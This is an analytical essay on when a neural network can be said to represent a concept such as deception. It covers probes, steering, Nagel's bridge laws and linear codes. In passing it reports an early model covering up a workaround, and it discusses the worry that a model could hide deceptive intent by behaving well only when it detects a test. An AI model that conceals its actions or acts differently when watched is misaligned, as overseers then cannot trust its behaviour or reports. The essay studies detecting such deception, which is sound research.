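# What must hold for a neural network to represent a human concept

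## The question and the ideas it rests on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the numbers it computes internally. Researchers often say that a network "represents" a human concept such as truth, deception or the sameness of two shapes. They base this claim on a mapping, a rule that takes the network's internal state and returns a value of the concept, such as "true" or "false". Mappings are easy to find, so the claim means little without a criterion for which mappings count.

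Deception is a typical case. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported linear directions that "encode deception" inside language models, about 20 in a three-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. They asked the models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The best classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. To count the directions, the researchers trained a classifier, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance.

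The classifiers sorted the arguments, but it is less clear whether they found deception. Boxo and colleagues concede that a model arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be truly deceiving. It is also odd that nearly a hundred directions all sort the arguments successfully. What would have to be true of the network for one of these directions to represent deception, rather than just work as a classifier?

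### Activation vectors, directions, probes and interventions

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for a given input, called an activation vector. A language model computes one at each layer for every word or word fragment, and researchers choose which position to study. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

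Suppose a toy network has the activation vector (1, 2, 5) when it answers honestly and (4, 6, 5) when it answers deceptively. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives (3, 4, 0), a direction in activation space that goes three steps along the first axis, four along the second and none along the third, from any starting point. Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product d·h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far a vector h lies along d. It is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for the honest vector and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 for the deceptive one.

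A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activation vectors. A linear probe computes the sum above, d·h, compares it with a threshold (4.7 would work here, halfway between the two scores) and outputs "deceptive" if the sum is higher. Many probes also subtract the threshold from the sum and convert the difference s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the deceptive vector, s is 2.5 and the probability is about 0.92.

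A probe only reads activations, while an intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value to see what follows. For example, an experimenter can add 5d to the honest vector, which gives (1, 2, 5) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 6, 5), and then run the remaining layers to see whether the answer turns deceptive. Researchers call this steering. It fits the linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption that an activation vector is a sum of vectors that each encode one concept. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and the model kept mentioning the bridge when they amplified it.

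Probes and interventions can give conflicting results. If the later layers of the toy network ignore the first two numbers, and vectors at other word positions produce the deceptive answers, the probe will be right every time and steering will do nothing. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports something like the converse in Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios that invited deception without instructing it. At the last position of the prompt, a probe predicted whether the model was about to deceive with only 53% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Yet directions taken from that position steered the model best, and one of them raised its average fabrication score from 6 to 46 on a scale of 0 to 100.

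### Vehicle, content and label

Philosophers of mind distinguish two things that the word "representation" can refer to. The vehicle is the internal state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction to interpretability researchers, who use the word "feature" both for a direction or neuron inside the network and for a curve or a dog's head in the picture. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that this usage blurs two lines of research, one into what a vision model represents (dogs, or just fluffy things?) and the other into which part of the model represents it.

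The English label that a researcher gives a vehicle is separate from both the vehicle and its content, and it can be wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked the labels on a set of published probes for truth, lies and deception. In one test they asked a model for a sum such as 7 + 6, told it to answer in square brackets, and ran the probes on two prewritten replies: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which means they usually ranked the false but obedient answer higher. The exception scored 0.96 here, but on another test it ranked every false answer above every true one. Despite their labels,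 most of these probes were at least partly tracking compliance with instructions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a feature for "concealed or deceptive actions" in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The feature was active while an early version of the model covered up a workaround. But such features could also be active when the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it, and Anthropic had to discard those cases before using the features for monitoring. Strongly amplifying another feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", unexpectedly made the model refuse more often and take the risky action less. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes disapproval of the action as well as the idea of it, though the disapproval isn't reflected in the label.

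Words and vehicles also need not match one to one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that a single neuron may cover several concepts and that a single concept may involve several neurons. The word "deception" may correspond to several vehicles. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probe scores for different types of deception in Gemma-2-9B, and some types look unrelated or even opposed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and allows that a network may have concepts that no human vocabulary covers.

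### Stating the mapping question

For an input x, let h(x) be the network's activation vector and c(x) the true value of the concept, say "deceptive" or "honest". A mapping is a function f from activation vectors to values of the concept. The least one can ask is that f(h(x)) = c(x) for nearly all the inputs one has tried. That alone is too weak, and most of the dispute over representation concerns what to add. The main candidates are these:

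- **Separation.** f must stay accurate on inputs where the concept parts company with its usual companions, as truth and compliance did in the square-bracket test.
- **Simplicity.** f must come from a limited class, such as linear functions. If h(x) merely copied the input text, a powerful enough f could work out the answer by itself, and its success would tell us about f.
- **Use.** If an experimenter moves the network from h to a new vector h′ with f(h′) = "deceptive", the network must go on to behave as it would if the answer really were deceptive.
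- **Isolation.** That same move must leave other concepts alone.

Probe accuracy alone has long misled people. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, researchers have known for years that an accurate probe may be detecting something other than the property it is named after. A probe's failure can also mislead, because a score below chance does not by itself show that the network no longer represents the truth.

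The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that four conditions are together enough for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust z-related behavior, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman leaves open whether all four are necessary. The information R carries about z is I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R), where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. For example, if z is whether an answer is deceptive, and half of all answers are, H(z) is 1 bit. A reading of R that correctly classifies 90% of deceptive answers and 90% of non-deceptive ones leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about z.

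Yetman illustrates the rest with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink at the printing works, but nobody's behavior towards ink depends on it, so it does not represent ink. Someone who can use the map only to mop up milk is not exploiting its information about the streets. A person who always lines up the map's compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto, so Yetman does not require that a representation lead to success.

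An accepted mapping links a word from psychology to a quantity from computing. Philosophers of science use the term "bridge law" for a statement that connects the terms of two theories in this way.

### Information, usability and use

Researchers mean different things by "represents." In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed the word's meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and sorted them into three levels.

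At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A problem with this definition is that a representation can never be mistaken. If an area of the brain responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, it represents "face or face-like outlet", so its response to an outlet is not an error. Level 1 also doesn't settle exactly what a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and they could equally well be said to represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture.

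Level 2 adds that the information must be useful for the system's goals, or in a format that it could use, or both. Signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a tangled form. Further along, in the inferotemporal cortex, a linear decoder can read off properties of that object. Level 2 also allows for error, because if the brain area's task is to find people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But the researcher has to assume what the task is and what kind of decoder is realistic, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about either. It also leaves open whether the system uses the information at all. A successful linear probe on a language model is Level 2 evidence.

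Level 3 requires actual use. Experimenters can change a monkey's judgment of which way a field of dots is drifting by intervening on a motion-sensitive area of its cortex, and this is a large part of the case that the area represents motion. But an intervention does not settle exactly what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives it to snap at prey, and they still dispute whether the state there means "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that have no effect yet, like a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound and will understand only later.

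Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, they asked visitors at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Some people thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody did the reverse. The frog's problem also applies to deception, though the review does not draw the parallel. Steering can show that a direction affects what a model does without showing whether the direction represents deceiving, stories about deceiving or breaking a rule.

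### Carrying information, representing, believing

Suppose a person reviews an AI coding assistant's work, and let p be the proposition that the reviewer has missed a bug in it. One might claim that the assistant carries information about p, meaning that some internal state varies with whether p is true. A stronger claim is that the assistant represents p, meaning that the state stands for p and the assistant uses it that way. A still stronger claim is that the assistant believes p, or that it intends to bring p about. Belief and intention lead to very different behavior, since an assistant that believes the reviewer has missed the bug can point it out, while one that intends the reviewer to miss it will hide it.

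Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability must identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as belief and intention. If we know only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, we can't tell whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one whose goal is a war.

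Deception by definition involves attitudes such as belief and intention. On the standard account that Williams and colleagues report, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to state what one does not believe. So a network could represent the concept of deception, for example while processing a spy novel, without deceiving anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish deception from merely misleading behavior. A stick insect misleads birds without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably following a reflex as well. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Labeling a model's output as deception of the poker player's kind requires knowing something about the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues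 suspect that for current language models there may be no fact of the matter about what these are.

Belief also differs from representation in more than degree. Baker and colleagues allow that a system could satisfy all three levels and have no beliefs. Smith and colleagues count a system as believing something to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behavior, so a system might have a belief with no internal state that a probe could find. They compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. Each instance may result from the program's search through possible moves, without anything in the program representing that kind of attack.

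Safety arguments usually need the claim about attitudes because they concern situations that nobody has tested. Developers can measure flattery from a model's behavior and train it away. But a model that intended to deceive them, and could tell when it was being tested, might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals", a claim about what the model aims at.

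Some uses require less. An alarm for a familiar kind of failure needs only information, provided that the correlation it relies on still holds when the alarm is used, which is often not the case. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested reads a model's activations as the model answers "Did you lie?". The probe scored 0.90 when the true answers came from a plain assistant and the false ones from a character such as a flat-earther. Its score dropped to 0.33 when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt.

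## Bridge laws: tying the terms of two theories together

People measured temperature with thermometers long before physicists explained it by the motion of molecules. To derive the laws of heat from the laws of motion, physicists had to connect the word "temperature", which does not occur in mechanics, to a quantity that does. A researcher who claims that a direction in a network's activations represents deception must make a similar connection, because the equations that define the network do not contain the word "deception". Philosophers have studied such connections mainly as part of reduction, the explanation of one theory by another.

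### Nagel's two conditions

Most later work on reduction either builds on or argues against the account that the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Suppose the theory to be explained contains a term A that the explaining theory lacks. Nagel sets two formal conditions:

- **Connectability.** Some additional assumption must connect what A stands for with something that the explaining theory already describes.
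- **Derivability.** With the help of such assumptions, all the laws of the old theory, including those that contain A, must follow logically from the explaining theory.

The connecting assumptions are called bridge laws. They are necessary because logic alone cannot introduce a new subject, except in ways that don't help. For example, "the gas consists of molecules" implies "the gas consists of molecules or the gas is hot". But it equally implies "the gas consists of molecules or the gas is cold", so this kind of inference could never yield a particular law about heat.

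Connectability does not guarantee derivability. If the assumption is only "if B, then A", one can't replace A with B in the old laws. A biconditional, "A if and only if B", allows the replacement, which turns each old law L into a statement L′ in the new theory's vocabulary. But L′ may not follow from the new theory. One could then add L′ as another assumption, though Nagel points out that this may add almost nothing to what the theory explains.

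### The gas law, step by step

Nagel's main example is the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Tešić sets out the derivation in more detail in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. The kinetic theory of gases treats a gas in a box of volume V as N molecules, each of mass m, that are tiny, perfectly elastic balls and obey Newton's laws.

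A molecule that hits a wall at speed v in the x-direction and bounces back changes its momentum by 2mv. If the box has length L, the molecule returns to that wall after a time of 2L/v, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall and adding up the contributions of all the molecules gives the pressure:

p = (Nm/V) × (average of v² in the x-direction)

On average the molecules move no faster in one direction than in another, so this average is one third of the average squared speed in all directions. A molecule's kinetic energy is half its mass times its squared speed. Writing E for the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, the equation becomes:

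pV = (2/3)NE

So far everything belongs to mechanics. The gas law, which experimenters found with thermometers and pressure gauges, is:

pV = NkT

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The law follows from the mechanical equation if one adds a bridge law:

E = (3/2)kT

Substituting (3/2)kT for E turns (2/3)NE into NkT. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the bridge law gives a mean kinetic energy of 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

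Only the last substitution needs the bridge law. Without it, kinetic theory predicts that doubling the mean energy of the molecules in a sealed box will double the pressure, but it doesn't predict how the pressure will change when a thermometer reading goes from 300 K to 600 K.

Tešić gives a reason for the bridge law besides its usefulness in the derivation. Two gases on either side of a movable piston exchange energy through collisions with it until their mean kinetic energies are equal. In thermodynamics, two bodies in contact for long enough reach the same temperature. So mean kinetic energy behaves in mechanics as temperature does in thermodynamics.

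### Meaning, convention or fact

According to Nagel, the meaning of "temperature" does not make E = (3/2)kT true. Most people who say that a glass of milk is at 10 °C know nothing about molecules and are not making a claim about molecular energy.

It might instead be a convention. The theory needs some link to measurement before any experiment can test it, and nobody can measure the mean energy of the molecules directly, so physicists may have decided to use temperature as its measure. Or it might be a factual hypothesis, which physicists can test by calculating the mean energy from other data, such as a gas's viscosity, and checking whether it is proportional to temperature. Nagel finds both views defensible. The same equation can be a convention when it is the theory's only link to experiment and become testable once physicists establish others.

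Nagel argues that the derivation needs an extra assumption even if physicists now define temperature as mean molecular energy. That definition gives the word a new meaning, so the formula that follows from it looks exactly like the gas law but isn't about the temperature that the old science of heat described. Deriving the old law also requires the hypothesis that temperature in the old sense goes with temperature in the new sense, and no definition can make that hypothesis true.

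### Ruling out arbitrary reductions

Anyone can satisfy the formal conditions by choosing premises from which the desired laws follow, so Nagel adds conditions about evidence and usefulness. If the gas law were the only result of kinetic theory, the theory would be what Nagel calls "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered", and the bridge law would have no support beyond the gas law itself.

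In fact the theory had support from elsewhere. Chemists had evidence for molecules from the proportions in which substances combine, and physicists had tested Newton's laws on many things other than gases. The theory also improved the laws it explained. Real gases depart from pV = NkT, partly because their molecules take up space and attract one another. Allowing for both leads to van der Waals' law:

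(p + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

The constant a reflects how strongly the molecules attract each other, and b reflects how much room each one takes up. Setting both to zero gives the simple law again.

Kinetic theory also connected results that had seemed independent. The constant in the gas law depends on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Physicists can calculate this number from thermal measurements, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, and the structure of crystals, and the answers agree. Evidence for one law therefore becomes indirect evidence for the others.

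For Nagel, whether one theory is reducible to another depends on when the claim is made. Thermodynamics is reducible to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700. A failure to derive one theory from another today may therefore reflect the current state of the theories rather than a permanent gap in nature.

### Correlation, law or identity

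Bridge laws often take the form of biconditionals, but a biconditional can be true by accident. Suppose every gas sample hotter than 300 K happens to be in a red container and every other sample in a blue one. Then a sample is hotter than 300 K if and only if its container is red. But the container's color does not explain the gas's temperature, and repainting the container would not cool the gas. The 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* states that chance co-occurrence is enough to make some biconditionals true but not enough for reduction.

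Philosophers disagree about how much more a bridge law must state. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend Nagel's approach and, according to Tešić, accept bridge laws that state only correlations. They think reduction is mainly meant to show that two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one count as evidence for the other, and a correlation is enough for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives an example of the second purpose. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gained acceptance partly because it recovered the predictions of optics.

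Lawrence Sklar argued for treating bridge laws as identities. On this view, light waves are electromagnetic waves rather than something that accompanies them, and temperature is mean kinetic energy. Identities shorten the list of things that exist, because there is one class of waves where there seemed to be two. They also leave less to explain, because the question of why two things always occur together doesn't arise if they are the same thing.

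The April 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry groups Kenneth Schaffner and Raphael van Riel with Sklar as philosophers who want bridge laws to be either identities or connections that hold by a law of nature. Nagel allowed both in a later paper. Van Riel notes that if temperature is mean kinetic energy, then mean kinetic energy is temperature, yet reduction is supposed to run in only one direction. He answers that reduction also depends on the concepts we use to think of the two things, and those concepts differ even when the things are identical.

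It is often hard to tell an identity from a reliable correlation. William Wimsatt advised scientists working on a reduction to treat apparent correlations as identities. An identity claim is easier to refute, because a single case in which one thing occurs without the other is enough.

### When the new theory corrects the old one

The simple gas law is strictly false of real gases, and a false law can't follow from true premises. Paul Feyerabend, Schaffner and others objected that Nagel's model therefore leaves no room for a reduction that corrects the old theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misreading because Nagel expected a good reduction to correct existing laws. Still, Nagel's formal conditions don't specify how a corrected law relates to the original.

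Schaffner proposed that the new theory need only yield a corrected version of the old one, provided that the two are strongly analogous. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues developed this into a procedure with three steps, which real gases illustrate:

1. Add suitable assumptions to the new theory and derive a special case. Kinetic theory, with assumptions about the size and attraction of molecules, gives (p + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = (2/3)NE.
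2. Use the bridge law to replace the new theory's terms. Putting (3/2)kT for E gives van der Waals' law.
3. Show that the result is strongly analogous to the old law. Van der Waals' law is still about pressure, volume and temperature, and it fits the data better than pV = NkT.

The procedure has safeguards against trivial reductions. The old theory must not follow from the added assumptions alone, and those assumptions must belong to the new theory's conceptual framework. The corrected version must keep the essential terms of the old theory and fit the evidence at least as well. The corrected version may cover only some of the old laws, in which case the reduction is partial. Allowing partial reductions matters for fields like psychology and neuroscience, which have few complete theories of the kind found in physics.

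Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle went further with New Wave reduction, which uses no bridge laws as premises. Instead, one builds an image of the old theory in the new theory's vocabulary, then judges how closely it resembles the original. If the resemblance is close, the reduction is smooth, and one may then treat the things the two theories describe as the same. If it is poor, the reduction is bumpy, and the new theory replaces the old one. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but the oxygen theory that replaced this explanation does not include phlogiston.

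Ronald Endicott replied that New Wave reduction reduces nothing when the new theory replaces the old one, and repeats Nagel's approach in different words when the fit is smooth. Endicott has a point about the word "reduction", but the scale is still useful for describing how much of an old concept survives.

### Matching structures about different things

Structuralist philosophers of science describe a theory as a set of mathematical structures and reduction as a mapping from one set to another. C. Ulises Moulines objected that such a mapping might be "an ad hoc mathematical relationship between two sets of structures", with no connection between the things the theories are about.

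A weight on a spring and an electric circuit show how this can happen. Let x be the position of the weight and q the charge on the circuit's capacitor, with one prime for a rate of change and two for the rate at which that rate changes:

mx″ + cx′ + Kx = 0

Lq″ + Rq′ + Sq = 0

In the first equation, m is the mass, c the friction and K the stiffness of the spring. In the second, L is the inductance, R the resistance and S the inverse of the capacitance. Swapping x for q, m for L, c for R and K for S turns one equation into the other. This exact match lets an engineer study a spring by building a circuit, but it does not show that the spring is a circuit or that friction is electrical resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nagel's approach avoids this problem if its bridge laws describe relations between the things the two theories' terms refer to.

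### A probe as a candidate bridge law

The philosophers above wrote about physics, biology and the mind. The applications to neural networks from here on are this report's own.

A statement about a probe might read, "On a given input, the network represents its answer as deceptive if and only if the probe score exceeds the threshold." This links a psychological word to a number computed from an activation vector, so it has the right form to satisfy connectability. High accuracy is only weak evidence that the statement is true. The match may be accidental, like the match between heat and red paint, or it may depend on a nuisance, an attribute that differs from the target concept but is correlated with it in the data. Compliance with instructions was such a nuisance for most of the lie detectors in the square-bracket test.

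A probe's accuracy is also usually measured against researchers' labels, whereas the bridge law is about what the network represents. If the network wrongly represents a false sentence as true, a truth probe that reads the network correctly will give the sentence a high score, and the test will count this as an error. A probe that is perfectly accurate even on sentences the network gets wrong may be detecting something other than what the network represents as true.

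If researchers defined "represents its answer as deceptive" to mean "has a probe score above the threshold", the statement would be true by definition, but Nagel's reply about temperature would apply. Any law they derived would be about probe scores, and they would still have to show that the scores correspond to deception in the ordinary sense. A convention is a reasonable starting point as long as other measurements can later test it. Such measurements existed for temperature, and different measurements of Avogadro's number agreed. The early signs for deception are less good, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found types of deception whose probe scores were unrelated or even opposed.

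Boxo and colleagues found nearly one hundred directions in some models, and how many of these could supply a bridge law for deception depends on whether bridge laws state identities. If correlations are enough, each direction could supply one. If bridge laws state identities, at most one direction can, because the scores along two different directions can vary independently and so are not the same property. Representing deception might still be identical with some larger pattern that includes all the directions, but then it would not be identical with any single probe score.

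The bridge law for temperature holds with the same constant k for every ideal gas, while a probe's direction is specific to one layer of one network. Jerry Fodor argued that psychology should not expect general bridge laws, because very different physical states could realize the same psychological kind.

### Which laws would have to follow

The gas derivation had a known law as its goal. A probe for a psychological concept needs something similar, because derivability requires that laws about the concept follow from facts about the network. For belief, the obvious place to look is folk psychology, the everyday understanding that people use to explain each other's actions. Suppose a person is checking a colleague's review of some code. Two everyday generalizations apply:

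- **Inference.** If the person believes that the colleague has missed a bug, and that a missed bug will reach users, the person will usually conclude that the bug will reach users.
- **Action.** If the person believes that the colleague has missed a bug, and wants the colleague to know about missed bugs, the person will usually mention it.

Neither generalization is as exact as the gas law, so one can expect at most an approximate derivation. To see what it might look like for an AI coding assistant, let s₁ be the probe score for "the reviewer has missed a bug", s₂ the score for "a missed bug will reach users" and s₃ the score for "the bug will reach users". Suppose a score above 4.7 means that the assistant believes the sentence. The generalization about inference then becomes the statement that if s₁ and s₂ are both above 4.7 at one layer, s₃ will be above 4.7 at a later layer.

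A researcher could check this on a thousand prompts and find that it holds. That would be useful evidence, but it would leave the statement as an extra assumption, the L′ that Nagel thought might explain next to nothing. Suppose, however, that the researcher examines the network's weights and finds that the later layer computes:

s₃ = s₁ + s₂ − 4.7

If s₁ and s₂ are both above 4.7, their sum is above 9.4, so s₃ is above 4.7. With scores of 7 and 6, for example, s₃ is 8.3. The statement now follows for every input, including untested ones. This is a derivation in Nagel's sense, because a law about belief follows from the network's arithmetic and the bridge law.

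The generalization about action is harder to derive because it contains the word "wants", which needs its own bridge law. Nagel simplified the gas example by assuming that temperature was the only term missing from mechanics. This simplification seldom works for everyday psychology, because what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together. So even an entirely correct belief probe might not let anyone derive what the assistant will do.

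Even with a second probe for wanting, the researcher would have to show how the two states together lead the assistant to mention the bug. That is impossible if the later layers ignore s₁. Derivability therefore requires the state that the probe reads to affect later processing in the way the laws of belief describe.

Interpretability researchers can inspect every number in a network whose weights are available. The physicists who developed kinetic theory couldn't follow each molecule in a gas, so they had to make statistical assumptions about how the molecules move. Interpretability researchers still have to discover general statements about what the numbers do, such as the equation for s₃. The derivation needs these statements as much as it needs the probe.

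### When the human concept fits badly

The toy network also differs from ordinary belief. If s₁ is 9 and s₂ is 2, then s₃ is 9 + 2 − 4.7 = 6.3, which is above the threshold. According to the bridge law, the assistant believes that the bug will reach users, even though it doesn't believe that missed bugs reach users. Its strong confidence in one premise makes up for its lack of belief in the other. People sometimes reason like this, but we wouldn't expect them to do so as a rule.

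A researcher could respond by rejecting the bridge law and looking for a better one. A failed probe is not by itself a reason to say that a network has no beliefs, just as a bad thermometer is not a reason to abandon the concept of temperature. Another quantity in the same network might obey the everyday generalizations more closely.

If nothing fits better, the researcher could revise the concept. The assistant would then have a state that resembles belief but follows a corrected law, in which confidence in one premise can substitute for confidence in another. Schaffner designed his revision for this kind of case, but the analogy with ordinary belief may not be strong enough. Van der Waals' law kept the concept of temperature and made better predictions with it. A state that followed only a few of the everyday generalizations about belief would have a weaker claim to be called "belief".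 The researcher could also split a concept. If different types of deception turn out to involve unrelated states that obey different laws, a theory of the network may need several terms for what English calls "deception".

At the far end of the New Wave scale, the new theory discards the human concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that reduction is sometimes best understood as eliminating the old entities in favor of the new ones, and some New Wave philosophers expected neuroscience to do this to parts of psychology. If a neural network's answers turned out to depend only on whether they complied with instructions, and never on whether they were true, the word "lying" would not help explain the network, and "compliance" would replace it.

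Dropping a concept requires both a bad fit and a better theory. The oxygen theory displaced phlogiston because it explained burning. A theory of a network that did without belief or deception would likewise have to explain the behavior that led people to use those words. That behavior would still be real, just as patients once thought possessed still had their symptoms after belief in demons declined. If an assistant misled a reviewer about a bug, the reviewer would still have been misled even if "deception" turned out to be the wrong word for what happened inside the network.

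## Linear decodability: reading a concept from activations

A bridge law for deception needs a quantity on the network's side, which researchers usually look for by training a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method to study what each layer of a network contributes. The probe computes a score s = w·h + b, and training fits the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples. In the toy network, w was the direction d and b was −4.7. For a concept with more than two values, such as part of speech, the probe has one set of weights for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

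Researchers then test the probe on examples held out of the training data. Accuracy is the share of these that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold. Many studies instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Like the lie-detector scores in the square-bracket test, it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two deceptive answers score 7 and 5, and two honest answers score 6 and 2. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show what besides the concept makes them rise or fall.

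A concept is linearly decodable from a layer if a linear probe predicts it well on held-out examples.

### Why look for linear codes

The best argument for linear probes is that networks compute in a similar way. Each unit in a layer typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple non-linear function. If a weighted sum of the activations separates honest answers from deceptive ones, a unit in the next layer can compute that sum. A concept that only a complicated function can recover might take the network several more layers to extract.

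Training can also push networks towards linear codes. The last layer of a classifier is a linear classifier, so the layers before it must make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio found that separability rose steadily with depth and attributed this to the last layer being linear.

The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from such findings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The weak version has plenty of support, including linear codes for sentiment, grammatical number and the latitude of places. Some models also represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. One study that the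 survey covers found linear codes mainly for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data.

A linear probe can fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong concept, even when the same information is linearly decodable in other terms. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece, the terms a human spectator would use first, were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabeled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

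### Codes that a linear probe misses

A network can also combine features by simple addition in a way that no linear probe can undo. Suppose one number in an activation vector is

h = a + 2b

where a is 1 if a message contains a question and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the message is polite and 0 otherwise. The possible values of h are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 1.5 reads b perfectly. But a is 1 when h is 1 or 3 and 0 when h is 0 or 2, so no threshold can read it, although checking whether h is odd would. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two properties involved. Both features here are linearly represented, because each adds its own fixed amount to the activation, but only b is linearly accessible. Linear accessibility is less restrictive than it sounds. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features a layer can store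 in this form may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a trained network that stores several things at different scales, much as h does. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single activation vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. Networks with 512 or more numbers in that vector stored the symbol at each position in its own set of directions. Networks with only 48 or 64 used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and marked its position by the size of the vector along that direction.

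The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to read it by removing one layer at a time. The largest component determines the first output symbol. The network then takes that symbol as input and removes its contribution, so that the next-largest component dominates. Reading the digits of 7.42 works similarly. Subtracting the 7 after reading it leaves 0.42, in which the 4 contributes the most.

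The 64-number network repeated 97% of its test sequences perfectly, so its activation vector must have contained the symbols. Yet neither a linear probe nor a more powerful probe with several layers could decode the whole sequence from that vector. A probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time was right about 98% of the time. This onion code saves space, since a separate direction for every symbol in every position would require nearly 300 directions in 64 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion codes in language models, and such codes suit only tasks that read a sequence back in order. Still, the onion code in this network refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general.

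Exceptions in language models are milder. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at angle zero, the day n days later is at

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

On the circle of weekdays, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and differ only in the second, which is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The circle is still linear in that it lies in a flat plane, but one direction is not enough to describe it.

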